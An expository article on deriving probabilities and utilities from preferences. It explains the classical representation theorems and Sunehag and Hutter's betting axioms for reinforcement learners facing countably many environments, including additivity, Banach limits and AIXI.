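# Deriving probabilities and utilities from preferences when an agent faces a countable class of environments

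## What does it mean to derive beliefs and utilities from preferences, and which environments are at issue?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it does not know what its options will lead to. The standard answer is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how good it is) by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the option with the highest total. A representation theorem is one reply to a sceptic who asks where the agent is supposed to get these probabilities and utilities, and why it should use numbers at all. It is a proof that any agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions, called axioms, chooses exactly as if it were maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities and utilities.

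The classical theorems date from between the 1920s and the 1950s and were mostly meant for a single choice by a human being. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent repeatedly acts and then receives an observation and a reward, raises a harder case. The agent makes a long series of choices in a world whose workings it does not know, and there may be infinitely many candidates for what that world is. Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists at the Australian National University, took up this case in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011). They asked whether an agent that chooses consistently must still have probabilities when the candidates form an infinite list.

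### Rationality as consistency

In this literature, an agent is "rational" if its choices are consistent with one another. A man who bets his savings on snow in the Sahara tomorrow can be rational in this sense, provided his other bets reflect the same confidence in snow. Economists long explained odd behaviour this way, by attributing odd beliefs or tastes to the person. Sunehag and Hutter think this fails as a description of people, whose choices in well-known experiments fit no set of probabilities and utilities. They think the theory works better as a norm, or as a design principle for artificial agents.

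An agent's choices can imply probabilities even if it never calculates them, provided it has views on enough choices. The agent could be a human, a dog, a computer or a set of rules, and it could reach its decisions in some quite different way. Someone who wants a pizza on time, and finds two companies equal in price and quality, needs only to believe that one is more often punctual. That belief doesn't determine a numerical probability. Numerical probabilities follow when the agent must take a position on every possible bet, which is why Sunehag and Hutter restrict their theorem to what they call complete decision makers.

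Philosophers disagree about how much such a theorem proves. People commonly use representation theorems to define an agent's degrees of belief and utilities, and to justify the demand that it should have probabilities and maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that the theorems can do neither. The first objection seems to matter less for the design of agents than for psychology. A designer can learn that any consistent program she writes will act like some program that uses probabilities, without deciding whether the implicit probabilities are "really" beliefs. The second objection matters in both fields, because a proof from axioms can persuade only those who accept the axioms.

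Another approach derives probability without considering choice. The physicist Richard Cox placed conditions directly on degrees of belief and argued that degrees of belief meeting them must obey the probability calculus. Sunehag and Hutter note that later authors found his original proof was not rigorous and his conditions needed technical additions.

### What each classical theorem assumes and yields

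John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in 1944, assumed the probabilities and derived the utilities. Their options are lotteries, which yield various prizes with stated chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has an example with three holidays. You like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and you are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, Bangkok must count as 3/4. Four axioms guarantee that this always works:

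- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in its ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order.

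The theorem then yields a utility for every prize, fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales.

In *Truth and probability*, an essay of 1926, Frank Ramsey (1931) held that one can measure a person's degrees of belief by the wagers she is willing to accept. He started with a proposition whose truth she does not care about for its own sake, such as how a coin lands. Suppose that she prefers one outcome to another, but is indifferent between getting the better one on heads and the worse on tails, and the reverse. Then her probability for heads is one half. Ramsey used this even chance to place her utilities on a scale, and then used the utilities to work out her other probabilities from the gambles she takes. He never gave a full proof, and Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls the theorem "somewhat incomplete".

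The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used a simpler method, based on bets for money. Your probability for rain is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it rains. If you would pay 70 cents for that ticket and also 70 cents for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it stays dry, a bookmaker can sell you both for 1.40 dollars and pay out only 1 dollar whatever the weather. Prices that break the rules of probability expose you to sure losses of this kind.

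In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage started with only states of the world, outcomes, and an agent's preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every state. If you would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, you presumably think heads is more likely. Savage defined comparative belief in this way, and from axioms on preference alone he derived a unique probability function, along with utilities that are again fixed up to the choice of zero and unit. His derivation requires preferences over an enormous range of acts, including some that nobody could perform, such as one that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

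Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives utilities from preferences when the probabilities are given. Sunehag and Hutter's theorem does the reverse. In reinforcement learning the designer supplies the rewards, so the scale of utility is set before the agent chooses anything. Sunehag and Hutter then derive the probabilities using only the agent's responses to bets. A bet is a list of payoffs, one for each possible outcome, and the agent accepts it, rejects it, or is content to do either. Sunehag and Hutter describe the result as a formal version and an extension of the approach of Ramsey and de Finetti.

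### Environments, policies and values

The bets that matter for a reinforcement learner concern the environment it is in. The definitions here follow *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015). At each time step, the agent picks an action from a finite set and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The *history* is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. An *environment* is a rule that returns an observation and a reward for each action, given the history. It is deterministic if the history and the action determine the observation and reward, and stochastic if they determine only the probabilities of the possible observation-reward pairs. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history.

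The *value* of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is the total reward that the policy earns there, with later rewards discounted so that the sum stays finite:

$$V_\nu^\pi = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and in a stochastic environment one takes the expected value of the sum. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, divides by the sum of the discount factors so every value lies between 0 and 1. This changes the scale but not the ranking of policies.

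Hutter's "heaven and hell" example uses very simple environments with two actions, where only the agent's first action matters. In environment A, taking action 1 first leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 at every step, and taking action 2 first leads to hell, with a reward of 0 at every step. With $\gamma = 1/2$, a policy that starts with action 1 has value $1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + \dots = 2$, and one that starts with action 2 has value 0. Environment B is the same with the actions swapped.

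Now suppose the agent knows only that it is in A or B. A policy that starts with action 1 is worth 2 in A and 0 in B, so we can write it as the list (2, 0). A policy that starts with action 2 is (0, 2). Each policy is then a bet with one payoff per environment. An agent that gives A the probability $p$ expects $2p$ from action 1 and $2(1-p)$ from action 2, so if it strictly prefers action 1, it acts as if $p$ were greater than one half. We can therefore learn something about its beliefs from one preference and the known rewards, but we would need its preferences between many more lists of payoffs to determine $p$ exactly.

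The environments play the role of Savage's states. In his theory, the agent has no control over the state. Environments meet this condition because each one is a complete rule, including its responses to actions the agent never takes. The agent's actions affect which observations and rewards it gets, but not whether it is in A or B. If it takes action 1 and gets a reward of 0, it learns that it is in B, but it can't use this knowledge because it is already permanently in hell.

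### Why the computable environments form a list

A class of environments is *countable* if one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. Finite classes are countable, and so are many infinite ones, but the class of all environments is not. Even the environments that show a fixed, endless sequence of zeros and ones whatever the agent does are too many to list. Given any list of such sequences, one can form a new sequence that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, which means the new sequence is not on the list.

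The *computable* environments, those whose replies some computer program can work out, form a countable class. A program is a finite string of symbols, which we can write in binary. There are finitely many binary strings of each length (two of length 1, four of length 2, eight of length 3), so we can list them all in order of length. Every computable environment has at least one program in this list.

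Leike thinks it is reasonable to assume that the true environment is computable. He argues that current quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable theories, and that a physical system of finite size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. He concedes that the usual model, including his own, treats the agent as separate from its environment, whereas a real robot is part of the world it acts on. This concession matters somewhat because the agents in this theory are often incomputable, and a computable world could not contain them.

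*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) defines a computable environment as a machine that reads actions and prints perceptions, and that may halt after finitely many actions or run for ever. By a theorem of Alan Turing's, no algorithm can identify in advance all the programs that will eventually stop printing perceptions. So a numbering of the environments that never stop exists, but no program can print it. The usual remedy is to include the programs that stop, whose "probabilities" can add up to less than 1. If a sequence begins with 0 with probability 1/2, with 00 with probability 1/4 and with 01 with probability 1/8, then the missing 1/8 is the probability that nothing follows the first 0. A function with such gaps is called a *semimeasure*.

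The enlarged class consists of the *lower semicomputable* semimeasures. For each of them, some program prints estimates that converge on the right probability from below, though one can never tell from the estimates how far off they still are. A program can list this class, which is countable, like the class of computable environments. Unlike that smaller class, it also contains a weighted average of all its members, given suitable weights, and Hutter's theory of universal agents uses it for that reason.

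### The universal prior and AIXI

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1960 to predict sequences with a probability that counts all the programs that could have produced the data. Let $U$ be a universal machine, one that can run the programs of every other machine, and let $l(p)$ be the length of program $p$ in bits. The universal prior of a finite string $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-l(p)},$$

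where a program counts only if no shorter opening part of it already prints $x$. This is the chance that $U$ prints $x$ first when coin tosses supply its program. For an agent that acts, the programs read its actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$ as well, and the sum runs over those that reply with the observed percepts (observations and rewards) $e_1,\dots,e_t$:

$$\xi(e_1\dots e_t \,\|\, a_1\dots a_t) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_1\dots a_t)\text{ begins with }e_1\dots e_t} 2^{-l(p)}.$$

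One can also write $\xi$ as a mixture $\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu$ over the lower semicomputable class. The *prior weight* $w_\nu$, the agent's probability for environment $\nu$ before it has observed anything, is then proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, with $K(\nu)$ the length of the shortest program for $\nu$. AIXI, the agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, follows a policy with the highest value under this mixture:

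$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} \in \arg\max_\pi V_\xi^\pi = \arg\max_\pi \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi.$$

In their 2015 paper, Sunehag and Hutter use the name more broadly, for the same rule with any countable class of environments and any strictly positive weights.

### Two kinds of additivity

AIXI's rule is an infinite sum, and it makes sense as an expectation only if the weights of the single environments account for all of the agent's belief. That is a stronger condition than it looks. A probability is *finitely additive* if the probability of "one of these" equals the sum of the separate probabilities for any finite number of exclusive possibilities. It is *countably additive* if the same holds for an infinite list of them. Compare two ways of spreading belief over environments 1, 2, 3 and so on:

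- Weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …: they sum to 1, the probability of the whole list, as countable additivity requires.
- Weight 0 for every single environment, and 1 for the whole list: every finite sum can still come out right, but the infinite sum is 0 where it should be 1.

An agent of the second kind is certain that it is in one of the environments but gives each one a weight of 0. If its weights are used in AIXI's formula, every policy scores 0. Savage's axioms do not exclude such an agent, because the probability function he derived is in general only finitely additive.

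## Why must an agent that judges every bet on finitely many outcomes have probabilities?

Sunehag and Hutter begin with the easier case of finitely many outcomes, where finite and countable additivity are equivalent. An agent is about to observe one of $m$ symbols, which might stand for the results of a horse race or the readings of a sensor. If the agent accepts a bet $x = (x_1,\dots,x_m)$, it gets $x_i$ when the symbol is $i$. If it refuses, it gets 0. Sunehag and Hutter describe the agent only by the set $Z$ of bets it finds acceptable, without initially mentioning belief.

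### The four axioms

Sunehag and Hutter call the agent rational if it meets four conditions:

1. Completeness: every bet is acceptable, rejectable or both.
2. Symmetry: a bet $x$ is acceptable exactly when its negative, $-x$, is rejectable.
3. Sums and multiples: if $x$ and $y$ are acceptable, so is $\lambda x + \gamma y$ for any numbers $\lambda, \gamma \ge 0$.
4. Sure gains: a bet with no negative payoff is acceptable, and a bet with only negative payoffs is not.

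In their 2015 paper, Sunehag and Hutter say that the first axiom describes the setting. Someone offers a bet and the agent must accept or reject it, or answer "both" if it doesn't mind which. The second axiom concerns the two sides of a bet, since the other party gets $-x$ when the agent takes $x$. An agent that would rather not hold one side should be willing to hold the other. The third concerns multiples and sums of bets. A multiple of a bet is the same bet at a different stake, and two bets that are each worth having should be worth having together. The fourth requires only that the agent accept a bet that cannot lose and reject one that is certain to lose.

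The axioms also cover choices between two bets. Sunehag and Hutter count $x$ as at least as good as $y$ if the difference $x - y$ is acceptable. Transitivity then follows from the third axiom, because if $x-y$ and $y-z$ are acceptable, so is their sum $x-z$.

### From acceptable bets to probabilities

The theorem states that for any such agent there is exactly one list of numbers $p_1,\dots,p_m$, none of them negative and with sum 1, such that

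$$\Big\{x : \sum_i p_i x_i > 0\Big\} \subseteq Z \subseteq \Big\{x : \sum_i p_i x_i \ge 0\Big\}.$$

The agent accepts every bet whose expected value under $p$ is positive and no bet whose expected value is negative. Sunehag and Hutter prove this with a geometric argument that is easiest to picture with two outcomes, where each bet is a point in the plane. The agent accepts every bet in the upper right quadrant, where neither payoff is negative, and none inside the lower left quadrant, where both are negative. They show that a straight line through the origin must separate the bets the agent accepts from those it rejects, and the slope of that line gives the odds.

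By the third axiom, $Z$ is a convex cone, a set that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. By the second axiom, the rejectable bets form the mirror image of this cone, $-Z$.

The two cones can share a boundary but no interior point. Suppose some bet $x$ lay in the interior of both. Then $x + d$ would be acceptable for every sufficiently small bet $d$, and $-x$ would be acceptable too. Their sum is $d$, so the agent would accept every small bet. By taking multiples, it would accept every bet, including certain losses, which the fourth axiom forbids.

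Two convex sets whose interiors do not meet have a flat boundary between them, which is a line for two outcomes, a plane for three, and a hyperplane in general. (Sunehag and Hutter cite the Hahn-Banach theorem here because it also works in the infinite case.) So there are coefficients $p_i$, not all zero, and a constant $c$ with $\sum p_i x_i \ge c$ for every acceptable bet and $\sum p_i x_i \le c$ for every rejectable one. The zero bet is both acceptable and rejectable, so $c = 0$. Any bet with $\sum p_i x_i > 0$ therefore cannot be rejectable, so by completeness it must be acceptable. Apart from the boundary, then, $Z$ is an entire half-space.

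We still need to show that the coefficients are probabilities. The bet that pays 1 for symbol $i$ and 0 otherwise is acceptable by the fourth axiom, so $p_i \ge 0$. Dividing all the coefficients by their sum makes them add up to 1 without moving the boundary. The resulting probabilities are unique because a half-space has only one boundary.

The proof uses completeness only to show that the cone $Z$ fills the half-space. Without completeness, $Z$ could be narrower, and many different planes could separate it from $-Z$, each corresponding to a different set of probabilities.

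The theorem leaves open what happens on the boundary, where the expected value is exactly zero. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, describe two people who both give heads a probability of 1/2. One of them wants the bet that loses 1 on heads and wins 1 on tails, and the other does not, so probabilities alone can't distinguish them. Sunehag and Hutter's axioms also allow such differences. The axioms don't imply the remark in their 2015 paper that only the zero bet can be both acceptable and rejectable for a strictly rational agent. An agent that accepts every bet with an expected value of at least zero satisfies all four axioms, and with a fair coin it finds either side of an even bet both acceptable and rejectable.

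### Three outcomes and a handful of answers

Suppose an agent bets on a football match that can end in a home win, a draw or an away win, with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. We write each bet as its payoffs in that order. We offer the agent $(1,-1,-1)$, an even bet on a home win, and it answers "either". Since the bet and its negative are both acceptable, the bet's expected value must be zero. So $p_1 = p_2 + p_3$, and a home win has probability 1/2.

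This one answer commits the agent on some other bets. For instance, the agent must accept $(2,-1,-1)$, which is the first bet plus a free ticket on a home win. It can still accept or reject $(0,2,-3)$, a bet on a draw against an away win, because the first answer doesn't settle how the other half of the probability divides between those two outcomes. *Information algebras of coherent sets of gambles in general possibility spaces* (2021) states the general fact that, under a closely related set of axioms, any coherent set of accepted bets is part of at least one complete set, and the bets shared by all the complete sets that contain it are exactly the ones in the original set.

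Suppose the agent also says "either" to $(0,2,-3)$. Then $2p_2 = 3p_3$, and together with the first equation this gives $p = (0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.2)$. Geometrically, the bets give two different directions in the boundary plane, which are enough to fix a plane through the origin. With $m$ outcomes, $m-1$ such answers are enough if none of the bets is a linear combination of the others. If the agent never says "either", we need more questions to estimate its probabilities. For example, if it will pay 0.49 but not 0.51 for a ticket worth 1 on a home win, we know only that $p_1$ lies between those prices, and we have to keep asking about prices in between.

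All its other answers now follow. The bet $(-2,1,4)$ has an expected value of $-1 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 0.1$, so the agent has to accept it. Imagine that it refuses and takes the other side, $(2,-1,-4)$. A bookmaker can then combine three bets that it accepts:

| Accepted bet | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times $(2,-1,-4)$ | 20 | −10 | −40 |
| 21 times $(-1,1,1)$ | −21 | 21 | 21 |
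| 6 times $(0,-2,3)$ | 0 | −12 | 18 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The agent loses 1 whatever the result. If it still kept the third axiom, every bet would become acceptable. It could add a large enough multiple of $(1,1,1)$ to any bet to offset the losses and make the bet acceptable, then remove the same amount by adding multiples of the sure loss. *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (2008) points this out for any cone of accepted bets that reaches the certain losses. Similarly, in logic, every statement follows from a contradiction.

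An agent with probabilities never accepts finitely many bets that together guarantee a loss. Each bet it accepts has an expected value of at least zero, so their sum does too, whereas a certain loss has a negative expected value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved this converse for betting prices in 1955.

The possibility of a sure loss is better read as a sign of inconsistency than as a practical danger, a view some philosophers trace back to Ramsey. The agent may never meet a clever bookmaker, and the philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that inconsistent prices also expose people to sure gains if the bookmaker is generous. The inconsistency is that our agent accepts three bets one by one but refuses the single bet $(-1,-1,-1)$, which has the same payoffs as the three together, so its choice depends on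 how we present the options. I think most people would count that as a fault in a decision rule even if nobody ever exploited it, but this is a judgement about what consistency requires, which the theorem cannot prove.

### Betting on one of two things

Marginal and conditional probabilities need no further axioms, because they arise when we restrict the bets. Suppose the agent can bet on the weather as well as the match. There are now six outcomes, and its answers imply these probabilities:

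| | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dry | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A bet on the match alone is a bet on all six outcomes that pays the same in rain and in dry weather, so the agent already has an opinion on it. If $r_{ij}$ is the probability of result $i$ with weather $j$, the expected value of a bet paying $x_i$ on result $i$ is $\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}x_i = \sum_i p_i x_i$ with $p_i = \sum_j r_{ij}$. These column sums are the *marginal* probabilities, here 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 again.

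For *conditional* probability we need bets that are void unless some event occurs. De Finetti had used bets of this kind. *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* describes his bet on "if $E_2$, then $E_1$", which the bettor wins if both events occur and loses if only $E_2$ does, and which is off if $E_2$ does not occur. Sunehag and Hutter obtain the same thing by setting all payoffs outside the event to zero. Take the even bet on a home win, void unless it rains. Its expected value is $0.1 - 0.2 - 0.1 = -0.2$, so the agent rejects a bet to which it is indifferent when the weather doesn't matter. Dividing the three numbers in the rain row by their sum, 0.4, cannot change the sign of any expected value and therefore changes no decision. It turns the row into probabilities:

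$$\Pr(i \mid j) = \frac{r_{ij}}{\sum_k r_{kj}} = \frac{\Pr(i,j)}{\Pr(j)}.$$

Given rain, a home win has probability 0.25, a draw 0.5 and an away win 0.25. Multiplying out the formula for both $\Pr(j\mid i)$ and $\Pr(i\mid j)$ gives $\Pr(i)\Pr(j\mid i) = \Pr(j)\Pr(i\mid j)$, which is a form of Bayes' rule.

Two ordinary bets can also be combined into one that is void unless it rains. A ticket that pays 1 if there is a draw in the rain costs this agent 0.2, and a ticket that pays 0.5 if it stays dry costs it 0.3. Together they cost 0.5 and return 0.5 if it stays dry, so the agent has in effect paid 0.5 for a ticket on a draw, with a refund if it doesn't rain.

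The construction fails when the event has probability zero, because the formula then divides by zero. The agent's decisions about bets restricted to that event can also break the fourth axiom. Suppose an agent gives rain probability zero and accepts every bet with an expected value of at least zero. It will accept a bet that loses 1 if it rains, whatever the score, and breaks even otherwise. Among rainy matches, that bet is a certain loss, so accepting it breaks the axiom. Zaffalon and Miranda avoid this with stricter axioms, taken from the theory of "desirable gambles". Their agent accepts every bet that might win and cannot lose, and it never accepts the zero bet. It therefore never accepts a bet that might lose and cannot win, since it would also accept the opposite bet, and the two add up to the zero bet. Such an agent can give rain probability zero and still have sensible views about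 what would happen if it rained, because its decisions about bets on the boundary of the cone contain the information that the probabilities leave out.

Sunehag and Hutter define the "informed" agent, which has seen some of the symbols, as the original agent restricted to bets that are void unless those symbols occur. This definition doesn't show that an agent must learn this way. The axioms apply only to bets that the agent judges at one time, so they allow it to judge differently after it sees the symbols.

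The usual argument for updating in this way is that an agent that plans to update differently can be led into another sure loss. Suppose our agent plans to lower its probability for a draw from 0.5 to 0.4 if it rains. A bookmaker sells it the void-unless-rain ticket on a draw for 0.5, and a second ticket that pays 0.1 if it rains for 0.04. If it stays dry, the agent gets its 0.5 back and is down 0.04. If it rains, the bookmaker buys the first ticket back for 0.4. The agent loses 0.1 on that ticket and receives 0.1 from the other, so it is again down 0.04. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the bookmaker must know the plan in advance. The argument is against adopting a different updating rule beforehand, so an agent that has no fixed rule and changes its mind when it rains may avoid the loss.

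### What the axioms presuppose

The third axiom is the most questionable of the four. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) defines the "Package Principle" as the requirement that an agent who ought to pay one price for a first bet and another for a second ought to pay the sum for both. This is often false for money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus. He might take either of two bets that each cost 2 dollars for a chance to win enough for a magazine, but he won't take both and risk having to walk home.

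The standard reply is that payoffs must be in units of utility. Losing the first 2 dollars matters little to the man, but if he loses the next 2 he misses his ride. The second bet therefore has a different list of utilities once he holds the first, so he hasn't refused the sum of two acceptable lists. This saves the axiom, but we can then use the theorem to infer an agent's beliefs only if we already know its utilities, on a scale where they add. Otherwise, when someone turns down an even bet on a home win, they may doubt the home team or may just be afraid of losing the money. Reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty because the rewards are given.

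The axioms also take the list of outcomes as given, so a loss counts as sure only if it happens under every outcome on the list. A woman who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved might give it a probability of 0.9. If the list contains both "true" and "false", she breaks none of the four axioms, although a mathematician who knows of the proof could take her money with no risk.

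Completeness and symmetry together require the agent to accept at least one side of every bet, whereas completeness alone only requires it to give an answer. Many sensible people would refuse both sides of some bets. Someone who knows little about football might pay up to 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if the home team wins, and sell one for no less than 0.6. At 0.5 she would neither buy nor sell. Zaffalon and Miranda regard gaps between buying and selling prices as a fact of real markets, and they treat agents with a single price for everything as a special case. Sunehag and Hutter themselves relaxed symmetry in 2015 to allow agents that accept both sides of some bets in order to learn.

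An agent with a single task may need only a qualitative belief, like the pizza customer in Sunehag and Hutter's example. A cleaning robot with fixed rewards for collecting dust and fixed penalties for falling down the stairs faces one bet for each course of action, and it need only rank those bets to choose well. The argument for exact probabilities depends on requiring the same agent to handle any rewards we might attach to the same events. For example, the robot might have to clean today and carry glassware down the stairs tomorrow.

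## What changes when there are infinitely many environments?

If the agent may be in any of infinitely many environments, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a bet becomes an infinite list of payoffs, $x = (x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots)$. Sunehag and Hutter keep the four axioms of the finite case, but completeness, which requires the agent to judge every bet, now depends on which lists count as bets. With three outcomes, every list of three numbers counts, but with infinitely many environments we have to decide whether to include a bet that pays 1 in all of them, or one that pays $k$ in environment $k$ and so has no upper limit. The kind of probabilities we can derive depends on this decision.

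### Which bets the agent must judge

Sunehag and Hutter assume that the bets form a *Banach sequence space*. In such a space one can add bets and multiply them by numbers, and every bet $x$ has a size $\|x\|$, called its norm. The distance between two bets is the norm of their difference. The space must also have no holes, which means that bets that draw ever closer to one another converge to some bet in the space. Two of these spaces matter most here:

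- $c_0$ contains the bets whose payoffs tend to zero, such as $(1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots)$.
- $\ell^\infty$ ("l-infinity") contains the bets whose payoffs are bounded, so that none lies outside some fixed range. The constant bet $(1, 1, 1, \dots)$ belongs to $\ell^\infty$ but not to $c_0$.

In both spaces, the norm of a bet is the size of its largest gain or loss (or the least upper bound of those sizes, if none is largest). Two bets are therefore close only if their payoffs are nearly equal in all environments at once.

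The restriction to $c_0$ suits problems in which rewards tend to zero along the list of environments. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, for example, an agent has to guess which program is producing a sequence. Sunehag and Hutter assume that the reward for any given guess tends to zero as the true program lies further down the list, because they expect later programs to be harder to guess, though they add that the assumption isn't strictly necessary. For a reinforcement learner, $\ell^\infty$ is more natural, since the values of its policies are bounded but need not shrink along the list.

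Both spaces have weighted versions. The space $c_0(w)$ gives each environment a positive weight $w_k$ and requires only that $w_k x_k$ tend to zero. With $w_k = 1/k$, payoffs can grow without limit as long as they grow more slowly than $k$. This allows every bounded bet, as well as a bet that pays $\sqrt{k}$ in environment $k$.

### How the bets determine the beliefs

Theorem 23 of the 2011 paper replaces the expected value of the finite case with a more general object. For any agent that meets the axioms on a Banach sequence space $X$, with $Z$ as its set of acceptable bets, there is a positive continuous linear functional $f$ such that

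$$\{x : f(x) > 0\} \subseteq Z \subseteq \{x : f(x) \ge 0\}.$$

A *linear functional* is a rule $f$ that gives each bet a number and satisfies $f(\lambda x + \gamma y) = \lambda f(x) + \gamma f(y)$. It is *positive* if it never gives a negative number to a bet without losses. It is *continuous* if it gives similar numbers to bets that are close together, which for a linear functional means that there is a constant $C$ with $|f(x)| \le C\|x\|$ for every bet $x$. The continuous linear functionals on $X$ make up its *dual space*. The dual spaces of the common sequence spaces are known, so one can look up which beliefs are possible for a given set of bets.

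Corollary 24 gives the two main cases. A countably additive probability describes the agent on $c_0$, but on $\ell^\infty$ the probability is in general only finitely additive.

One can see why from the truncations of a bet. Let $p_k$ be the value that $f$ gives to a ticket that pays 1 in environment $k$ and nothing elsewhere, and let $x^j$ be the bet $x$ with all payoffs after the $j$-th environment set to zero. Since $x^j$ is a combination of finitely many tickets, linearity alone gives

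$$f(x^j) = p_1x_1 + \dots + p_jx_j.$$

In $c_0$, the distance between $x$ and $x^j$ is the largest payoff after position $j$, which tends to zero as $j$ grows. By continuity, $f(x)$ is therefore the limit of $f(x^j)$, which is the infinite sum $\sum_k p_k x_k$. The weights also have a finite total, because a bet that pays 1 in the first $n$ environments and nothing afterwards has norm 1, so $p_1 + \dots + p_n \le C$ for every $n$. Unless all the weights are zero, dividing them by their total gives probabilities that sum to 1.

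In $\ell^\infty$ the same reasoning stops at the constant bet. Its truncations pay 1 in the first $j$ environments and 0 in the rest, so they remain at distance 1 from it for every $j$. Continuity then places no condition on $f(1,1,1,\dots)$ beyond what positivity already requires, namely that it be at least the sum of the $p_k$. In general,

$$f(x) = \sum_k p_k x_k + g(x),$$

where $g$ is a positive functional that gives 0 to every bet in $c_0$. Changing finitely many payoffs, even by a great deal, never changes $g$.

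The other spaces yield other conditions on the weights:

| Bets allowed | Largest kind of payoff, by example | Form of $f$ | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell^1$: payoffs whose sizes have a finite sum | $2^{-k}$ | $\sum p_kx_k$ | bounded, but the total may be infinite |
| $c_0$ | $1/k$ | $\sum p_kx_k$ | $\sum p_k$ finite |
| $\ell^\infty$ | 1 | $\sum p_kx_k + g(x)$ | $\sum p_k$ finite |
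| $c_0(w)$ with $w_k = 1/k$ | $\sqrt{k}$ | $\sum p_kx_k$ | $\sum k\,p_k$ finite |

On $\ell^1$ an agent can give every environment the same weight, $p_k = 1$, because the sum $\sum x_k$ is finite for every bet in the space. These weights are not probabilities, because their total is infinite and can't be rescaled to 1. In the last row, weights proportional to $1/k^2$ have a finite total but fall too slowly. They would give an infinite expected value to the bet that pays $k/\ln(k+1)$ in environment $k$, which $c_0(w)$ contains. Sunehag and Hutter point out that enlarging the space from $c_0$ to $\ell^\infty$ loses countable additivity, and that enlarging it further to $c_0(w)$ restores it but limits how slowly the weights may fall.

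Countable additivity on $c_0$ is a limited result because it doesn't determine how an agent judges bets outside $c_0$. For example, a bet that pays 1 if the environment's number is above 10 is outside $c_0$, because it pays 1 in infinitely many environments. An agent that judges only bets in $c_0$ need not evaluate it. The infinite sum is one way to extend the agent's judgments to such bets, but Sunehag and Hutter note that there are others.

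### Beliefs that settle on no environment

The functional $g$ is hard to picture because no formula covers all cases. Sunehag and Hutter construct an example from ordinary limits. For a bet $x$ whose payoffs converge, let $L(x)$ be their limit. $L$ is linear and continuous, but it is not defined for bounded bets whose payoffs don't converge, such as $(1, 0, 1, 0, \dots)$. The Hahn-Banach theorem guarantees that $L$ has a linear and continuous extension to all bounded bets. Sunehag and Hutter call the extension a *Banach limit*.

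Many mathematicians also require a Banach limit to give a bet the same value after its first payoff is deleted and the rest move up one place. The alternating bets $(1,0,1,0,\dots)$ and $(0,1,0,1,\dots)$ must then have the same value. They add up to the constant bet, which has value 1, so each is worth 1/2, which is also the long-run average of its payoffs. But some bets have no long-run average. If a bet pays 1 once, then 0 twice, then 1 four times, then 0 eight times, and so on, its average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, and different Banach limits give the bet different values. The Hahn-Banach theorem guarantees that a consistent set of values exists but doesn't specify one.

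An agent can combine a Banach limit with ordinary weights. Take

$$f(x) = \tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k}x_k + \tfrac12 L(x),$$

and let the agent accept a bet whenever $f(x) \ge 0$. It meets all four axioms. Now offer it a bet that loses 1 in each of the first ten environments and gains 1 in every later one. The weights $2^{-k}$ of the first ten add up to $1 - 2^{-10}$, and those of all the others to $2^{-10}$. The infinite sum is therefore $-1 + 2^{-9}$, or about $-0.998$. The payoffs converge to 1, so $L(x) = 1$, and

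$$f(x) = \tfrac12(-1 + 2^{-9}) + \tfrac12 = 2^{-10} \approx +0.001.$$

The agent accepts the bet. An agent that used only the sum would reject it firmly.

The same happens with any finite number of losing environments, not just ten. If the bet loses in the first $n$ environments and wins in the rest, then $f(x) = 2^{-n} > 0$, so the agent accepts it. Yet the agent rejects every truncation of the bet, since a truncated bet has $L = 0$ and only the sum counts. On $c_0$, the space of bets whose payoffs tend to zero, the agent makes the same decisions as one that uses the sum alone, so offering such bets can't distinguish the two.

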